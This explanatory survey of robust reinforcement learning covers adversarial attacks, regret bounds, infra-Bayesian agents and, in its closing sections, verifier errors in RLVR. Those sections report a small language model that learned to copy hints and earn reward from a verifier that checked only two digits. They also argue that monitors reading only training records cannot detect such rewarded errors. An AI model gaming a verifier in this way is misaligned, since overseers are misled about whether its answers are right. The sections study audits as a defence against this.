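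Later methods mostly changed how to find high-regret environments. According to *Enhancing the Hierarchical Environment Design via Generative Trajectory Modeling* (2023), a 2021 method generated environments at random and trained on those with high regret, a 2022 method made environments gradually more complex, and a 2023 method also rewarded variety.

### Attacks that leave reward within reach

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, January 2026) proposed limiting the adversary according to how much reward the agent can still obtain. In its motivating example, an agent can recover from badly corrupted observations in an open field, but the same corruption makes crossing a narrow bridge impossible. A fixed attack strength is therefore too weak in the field or too strong on the bridge.

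For each state and action, let $Q_{\text{normal}}$ be the best attainable return without an attack and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ the best attainable return under the strongest one. An attack is *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it can still earn at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}}-Q_{\text{worst}}).$$

With values of 10 and 2 and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a value of at least 6.8. Roughly, the agent then switches to a safer action only if its worst-case gain is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its loss in normal conditions, or 1.5 times when $\alpha=0.6$. Xu and Mannor's method gives the same ratio when the estimates have a weight of $\lambda=\alpha$.

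In a small grid world with known rules, the ordinary worst-case planner avoided the path to the goal because of the dangerous cells near it, while the reward-preserving version with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal.

For larger problems, nobody can compute the best policy against every attack, so Schott and colleagues instead use a slowly updated copy of the current policy. They train a network to predict the copy's return under attacks of different strengths. At each step, they find the greatest attack strength that satisfies the condition, then draw the actual strength at random so that it rarely exceeds this maximum.

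The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with attacks on its observations. Training at one constant strength produced policies that coped with that strength but not with much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the strength uniformly at random gave broader protection. In the main comparison, reward-preserving training with $\alpha=0.6$ performed better than both, with and without an attack. With other kinds of attack, policies trained for one strength were sometimes slightly better at that strength.

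The evidence is still limited. It comes from one robot, with three training runs per setting, and Schott and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the attack limits by trying many values on that same robot. They left attacks on the dynamics, where the bridge problem is most severe, for future work.

### When caution is worth its price

Caution can sacrifice almost no reward. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives an example in which going left is best under the estimated dynamics and going right is nearly as good, but a small change in the dynamics makes left a very bad choice and right the best one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that, even with only two possible models, the policy that is optimal when such changes are ignored can have a worst-case return below the robust policy's by an amount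 proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the reward per step is at most 1, no policy's return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the shortfall can be a fixed fraction of the maximum return.

These examples show what can happen, but measured results vary. Caution lowers performance in normal conditions and improves it in bad ones. For Xu and Mannor's machine, caution was worthwhile if the chance of the worst case was above 35%. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's repair problem, the state-based policy lost 2.2 points in normal conditions and gained 1.16 in the worst case, so that chance would have to exceed about 65%. With their smallest uncertainty set, the gain was only 0.16.

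A higher premium may still be reasonable for an owner who can't absorb a large loss, even when the costs really are random. Xu and Mannor also ran each policy 300 times with running costs drawn at random from their intervals, so that the estimates were right on average. The policies that trusted the estimates had the lowest average cost, but they did worse on measures that give large costs more weight.

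An average reward can also hide safety violations. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer using two methods. One used random physics, and the other also penalised uncertain safety outcomes. Both performed equally well, at 99.6%, but the first method exceeded the arm's joint limits in every episode, while the second stayed within them in 84% of episodes.

Rare disasters may not appear in tests. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of completing 20 test episodes without a failure, and a 37% chance of completing 100. Even 300 episodes without a failure only rule out, at 95% confidence, failure rates above about 1%.

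The designer should test the ordinary and the cautious policy under the same normal and bad conditions. The results show how much performance the cautious policy loses in normal conditions, how much it gains in bad ones, and how likely bad conditions must be for it to do better on average. If bad conditions occur by chance, the designer can compare that threshold with records of how often they have occurred. The designer should also test a policy trained with random variation, since it may offer similar protection while losing less performance in normal conditions.

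It also helps to train a new policy only in the bad conditions. If it does no better there than the ordinary policy, caution probably can't improve results in those conditions. If it does much better than the cautious policy, protection is possible but the cautious training didn't find it, and a different training method may help more than a larger uncertainty set.

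## Can a system find out which parts are adversarial?

A cautious system loses reward unnecessarily when the parts it guards against turn out to be random. A system that acts many times could avoid much of this loss by starting without caution and adding it only where results are worse than expected. Lim and colleagues gave an algorithm that does this when some state-action pairs are adversarial, the rest are random, and the learner doesn't know which are which. The algorithm works because the learner sees the reward that the designer cares about. When a faulty verifier supplies the reward, the learner sees only a substitute and cannot tell from its training data which rewarded answers are wrong.

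### How averages can hide an adversary

Lim and colleagues begin with an example in which a learner that assumes randomness keeps making a bad choice. In a version of the example with a van, the van can take three routes. The main road always earns 5. The canal route leads to a roundabout, where a traffic controller sends the van either to a quay, which earns 6, or to a tunnel. The tunnel earns 6 if the controller keeps both lanes open and 2.5 otherwise. The hill route leads straight to the tunnel.

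At first the controller cooperates, sending the van through the quay on all $T$ of its trips by the canal route. The van also makes $T$ trips by the hill route, and it earns 6 on every trip by either route. Then the controller turns hostile and sends the van into the tunnel with a lane closed on the next $T$ trips by the canal route, so the van earns 2.5 on each.

A learner that assumes fixed probabilities now estimates that the roundabout leads to the quay half the time. It has seen $T$ tunnel trips that earned 6 and $T$ that earned 2.5, so it values the tunnel at 4.25. Its estimate for the canal route is therefore

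$$\tfrac12\cdot6+\tfrac12\cdot4.25=5.125.$$

This is still more than the main road's 5, so the learner stays on the canal route. But over $3T$ trips it has earned only $6T+6T+2.5T=14.5T$, which is $0.5T$ less than the $15T$ it would have earned on the main road.

The estimate is wrong because the good tunnel trips all came from the hill route. Whenever the roundabout led to the tunnel, the tunnel was bad. The learner treats these two events as independent, which is the same mistake as averaging the two drawbridges that open and close together. A separate average for each route would have revealed the error, since the canal route's average falls below 5 after $0.4T$ bad trips. But a problem with many states has far too many policies to keep an average for each.

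### A test for disappointing results

OLRM, an algorithm by Lim and colleagues, keeps a list of pairs it treats as adversarial. The list starts empty, and the designer supplies an uncertainty set for every pair.

1. **Plan.** Compute the best policy, using the worst case for every pair on the list and an optimistic estimate for every other pair. The optimism shrinks as data accumulate.
2. **Act.** Follow the policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled or a pair fails the test below.
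3. **Update.** Add a failing pair to the list, then plan again.

The test compares predictions with results. On the $j$th visit to a pair, let $\hat P_j$ be the estimated probabilities of the next state, $V_j$ the values that the current plan gives to those states, and $s'_j$ the state that actually follows. After $n$ visits, the pair fails if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{s'}\hat P_j(s')V_j(s')-V_j(s'_j)\Big]>5H\sqrt{nS\ln\frac{4SAH\tau^2}{\delta}}.$$

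Here $\tau$ is the number of steps taken so far, $\delta$ is a small error probability, and $S$, $A$ and $H$ are the numbers of states, actions and steps per episode, as before. For a random pair, good and bad surprises mostly cancel, and the probability that any random pair ever fails is at most $2\delta$. An adversarial pair can keep passing only if its total shortfall grows no faster than about $\sqrt n$, which means its average loss per visit shrinks towards zero.

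OLRM's test responds only to harm, whereas Bubeck and Slivkins's bandit tests check for any sign that rewards aren't random. An adversarial pair that does no harm will pass OLRM's test indefinitely, even if its pattern is plainly not random. OLRM therefore finds the parts that have already harmed it, but may miss others that could.

Over $K$ episodes, the algorithm's regret is of order $SH^{3/2}\sqrt{AK}$, the same as if every pair were random. The bound does not grow with the number of adversarial pairs, or with the amount by which the dynamics change, as the bound by Jin and colleagues does. The algorithm also avoids the exponential regret of the combination lock and the $K^{2/3}$ rate for unknown adversarial steps.

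OLRM can do this because its benchmark is weaker than the best policy in hindsight. It only has to match the minimax policy of a planner who knows which pairs are adversarial. If the adversary does less harm than it could, the best policy in hindsight may get much more reward than that, but OLRM doesn't have to match it.

In an experiment on a scaled-down version of the three-route example, a version of OLRM for tasks without episodes earned more total reward than this ideal minimax policy. It collected the higher rewards while the adversary was benign and stopped relying on them afterwards. UCRL2, a standard algorithm that assumes random dynamics, earned less than the minimax policy, and a planner that treated every state-action pair as adversarial did poorly.

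The test can be very slow. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode and $\delta=0.05$, a pair that comes up once per episode fails after about 9,000 visits if every visit falls short of the prediction by 20, the most an episode can earn. If the average shortfall is 1, the pair fails after about 4.8 million visits. That delay is tolerable when the harm is late parcels, but it makes the test useless against an adversary who needs to succeed only once.

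The designer must also know the uncertainty sets in advance. Lim and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that a learner could, with very similar regret, find the right set in a nested family, where each set contains the one before it.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

For each pair, OLRM chooses between a single fixed distribution and a known set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) allows hypotheses that specify some probabilities and leave others to an adversary. A hypothesis $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a convex set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes, often called a *credal set*. In every round, the adversary may choose any distribution in the set, based on everything that has happened so far. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot, fixed probabilities describe fairly well the robot's own movements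 and the objects it handles, but the behaviour of the people around it can only be narrowed down to a set of distributions.

The learner starts with a collection of hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. Its regret against a true hypothesis $M$ is

$$T\,\max_a\,\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_p[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}],$$

where the first term is what the best action guarantees over $T$ rounds if $M$ is all the learner knows.

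Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the van's main road pays 5 and there are eleven hypotheses about the shortcut: that its average payment on any day is at least 0, at least 1, and so on up to at least 10. If an adversary controls the payment but never lets the average drop below 7, the hypotheses from 0 to 7 are all true. A learner with low regret against every true hypothesis must earn almost 7 a day in the long run. If the payments are random with an average of 9, it must earn almost 9. The learner benefits from whatever regularity exists without having to decide whether the shortcut is adversarial.

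When there are only a few actions, an existing algorithm, Exp3, is enough. It earns nearly as much as the best fixed action, which earns at least what any true hypothesis guarantees. The theory matters when the actions are whole policies or when there are infinitely many.

Appel and Kosoy work out which collections of hypotheses are learnable, meaning that regret can grow as $T^q$ for some $q$ below 1. The learner keeps an estimate of how outcomes depend on actions. Some hypotheses, if true, would let the learner get more reward than it expects under the estimate, but they fit the estimate so closely that its actions won't soon refute them. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* is the largest such gap in reward among hypotheses within about $\varepsilon$ of the estimate, when the learner chooses its actions to make that gap as small as possible.

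The problem is learnable if the gap shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$ and the learner can keep its total estimation error growing more slowly than $T$. It is not learnable if the gap shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$. A gap proportional to $\varepsilon$ gives regret of about $\sqrt T$, and one proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ gives about $T^{3/4}$.

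The estimates come from a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true hypothesis would profit whenever the odds were outside its set, but it can never own more than the total wealth, so the odds can't stay outside for long. For 1,000 hypotheses and an error probability of 1%, the total squared error is at most $\ln(200{,}000)$, or about 12, however long the market runs.

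Another bettor profits when the market's predicted reward is too high. Without it, the market could keep predicting a reward of 0.9 on an arm that yields 0.8, because a hypothesis that the reward will be at least 0.7 is consistent with both numbers.

For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the method's regret against the minimax value over $K$ episodes is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AK}$ if an episode's total reward is at most 1. The regret of the earlier algorithm by Tian and colleagues grows as $K^{2/3}$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new method needs 160 million episodes to bring average regret down to 0.1, while the earlier one needs 320 million. However, unlike the earlier algorithm, the new method is not computationally efficient.

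### When can a computer run such a learner?

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a case where learning is both fast and computationally feasible. Actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The adversary controls whatever the equations don't determine. For example, the equations might relate a van's battery use to its speed and load but not constrain its tips.

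Their learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it has reason to expect, which is very small at first. It picks the action with the best worst case, giving little weight to outcomes far outside the region, and repeats that action. Once the average outcome lies clearly outside the region, the learner enlarges it and chooses again. The number of enlargements grows only with $\ln T$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$. (A first version, which repeated each action for a fixed number of rounds, had regret of order $T^{2/3}$. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from the researchers' notes.)

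Like OLRM, this learner never discovers everything the adversary could do. If the adversary always avoids some kind of outcome, the learner can't tell from the data whether that outcome was possible. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this doesn't matter for regret, because an outcome that never happens causes no loss.

Small changes make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the shape of all probability distributions over a finite list) or the actions form a cube, even finding the best action for a known hypothesis is NP-hard. In one example, planning is easy but learning is still hard, so an efficient planner does not guarantee efficient learning. Nobody yet has an efficient version of Appel and Kosoy's learner for problems with states.

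### An agent that never changes its mind

The broader theory behind these learners is *infra-Bayesianism*, in which an agent averages over uncertainties that have credible probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind and tested it on bandits.

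In one test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may choose new probabilities in every round. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 keeps giving more reward. If the probabilities were 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 for 10,000 rounds, the agent would collect 3,000 less reward than it could have.

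Aryal and colleagues call this the correct behaviour, since an adversary might make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payments. The bandit results suggest that it is more caution than the threat requires. By Zimmert and Seldin's bound, Tsallis-INF falls at most about 570 short of the better arm over 10,000 rounds, whatever the adversary does:

| | Payments at their worst (0.3 and 0.4) | Arm 1 keeps paying 0.7, arm 2 pays 0.4 |
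|---|---|---|
| Always pull arm 2 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Tsallis-INF, guaranteed | 3,430 | 6,430 |

The agent ignores the evidence because it has only one hypothesis and so has nothing to learn. If we added a second hypothesis, that arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.6 in every round, a learner like Appel and Kosoy's would have to earn about 0.6 per round whenever that hypothesis was true.

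A second test did leave the agents something to learn, namely which of two arms gave a reward more often. One arm did so with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the arm with the higher probability could also cause a loss of 1,000. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of this loss per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worst case across safe and risky worlds, but it used ordinary averaging to learn which arm gave a reward more often. The table gives the median regret of three agents that always chose the action that looked best.

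| Agent | 99% of worlds are risky | 1% of worlds are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian, correct prior | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian, prior of 1% risky when 99% are | 609.6 | |

Not committing to a probability protected the agent from a badly wrong prior, but in safe worlds it led to almost the highest possible regret. The agent's regret there was 39.6, which means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

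The higher-reward arm yields 0.4 more per pull in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one, so an agent should avoid it if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A designer who is confident only that the chance exceeds 4% doesn't need infra-Bayesian methods to avoid that arm. The experiments had no states and only small sets of hypotheses, so they don't show how an infra-Bayesian agent would do in longer tasks.

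### What a verifier's verdicts cannot reveal

In all of these problems, any harm the adversary does lowers a reward the learner can observe. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the case where the learner observes only a verifier's verdicts. It assumes the verifier accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones. The training record may contain every question, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

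Their proof compares two ways of labelling the same answers. An example is the arithmetic problem from Egashira and colleagues' study, with a verifier that accepts two of three answers.

| Answer | Verdict | Labelling 1 | Labelling 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | accept | right | wrong |
| −33.0534 | accept | wrong | right |
| no number | reject | wrong | wrong |

If training is run twice with the same random numbers, once in a world where labelling 1 is true and once where labelling 2 is, the two records will be identical however long training lasts. Both runs start from the same model, so they produce the same first answers. The verifier gives the same verdicts, because it doesn't depend on the true labels, and so the model receives the same update. The same argument applies to every later step.

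A monitor that reads only the record cannot detect whether there are any rewarded errors, because a world in which every accepted answer is right produces the same record. Its rate of correct alarms therefore equals its rate of false alarms. Even a monitor that is told errors exist cannot identify them, because its judgment of any accepted answer has at least a 50% chance of being wrong under one of the labellings.

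No adjustment to training can guarantee fewer errors without the risk of making right answers less likely. For example, an update that makes −33.0534 less likely without making 79.637 less likely improves the system under labelling 1 but harms it under labelling 2.

The last result covers every penalty computed from the model and the verdicts, including the KL penalty. The KL penalty doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones, but it can still limit how much the model changes. With a KL divergence of 0.02 from the reference model, the probability of a rewarded error can differ from its original value by at most 10 percentage points.

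These results rule out a guarantee for every possible labelling, but they don't imply that every monitor fails in practice. For example, a person can tell that labelling 2 is false by checking the arithmetic, though not from the verdicts alone. Similarly, Zhang's audit before training worked because about 100 extra tests per task supplied information that the original tests lacked.

A rising reward doesn't show that a model is giving more right answers. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the verifier accepted two thirds of a model's answers at the start, and the reward rose during training in every case. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, the share of right answers rose too. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50%, it fell throughout.

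### Breaking the deadlock with audits

An *audit* reveals whether an accepted answer is right, which rules out every labelling that disagrees. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the direction of training. Let $g$ be the gradient that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and $h$ the gradient that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. Ordinary training follows $g$. Subtracting a multiple of $h$ from $g$ is meant to reduce accepted errors, but it can also suppress right answers, because right and wrong answers share the same parameters. In one simulation, it reduced both right and wrong answers at first.

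They therefore subtract only the part of $h$ that is perpendicular to $g$:

$$\text{update}=g-\lambda h_\perp,\qquad h_\perp=h-\frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. A small step in the direction $h_\perp$ doesn't affect the acceptance rate. Accepted answers are either right or wrong, so whatever the correction takes from the errors goes to the right answers. The rate of accepted errors changes at speed

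$$h\cdot g-\lambda\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2,$$

and falls if $\lambda$ is large enough, provided that $h_\perp$ isn't zero.

The trainer can estimate $h$ without auditing every answer. If each accepted answer has a 25% chance of being audited, counting each error found as four errors gives an estimate that is right on average. This is the importance weighting that bandit algorithms use. The estimate gets noisier as audits get rarer, and it doesn't measure errors in types of answers that auditors never check.

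Moya and colleagues tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each question included a hint with only those two digits right, so copying it earned full reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

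| Training | Right answers on new questions |
|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% |

With verdicts only, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers. Auditing a quarter of them worked almost as well as auditing all of them. But the digit task had one obvious way to cheat, which the model had learned before the audits began, and the audits were always correct. A subtler exploit, or auditors who were also fooled, would weaken the correction.

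Detecting errors takes far fewer audits than correcting them. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditors would have to repeat the check as training proceeds, because the share of errors can change.

### Why one learner succeeds and the other can't

OLRM gets different information from the monitors in the impossibility proof. Lim and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward of every state and action and sees the next state. Kosoy and Pathak also assume that the learner sees the outcome and knows its reward. An adversary can then do harm only by causing outcomes that are visibly worse than expected.

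A verifier's errors don't show up in OLRM's test. If a model writes "python" and the verifier accepts the answer, the predicted and received rewards are both 1. The shortfall is zero on every visit, so the test would never fail, even if every answer were wrong.

Audits help because they show the learner the true reward on a sample of its answers. In the earlier bandit example, a learner that followed the verdicts for a million rounds settled on made-up programs and gave up almost 600,000 in true reward.

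Suppose the learner instead ignores the verdicts and learns only from audits of a random 1% of rounds. Over those 10,000 rounds, an adversarial bandit algorithm has a regret of about $\sqrt{2\times10{,}000}\approx141$, leaving out constants. The audited rounds are a fair sample, so the regret over the whole run is about 100 times as large, or 14,100. That is ten times the regret it would have if it saw the true reward every round, but a small fraction of 600,000.
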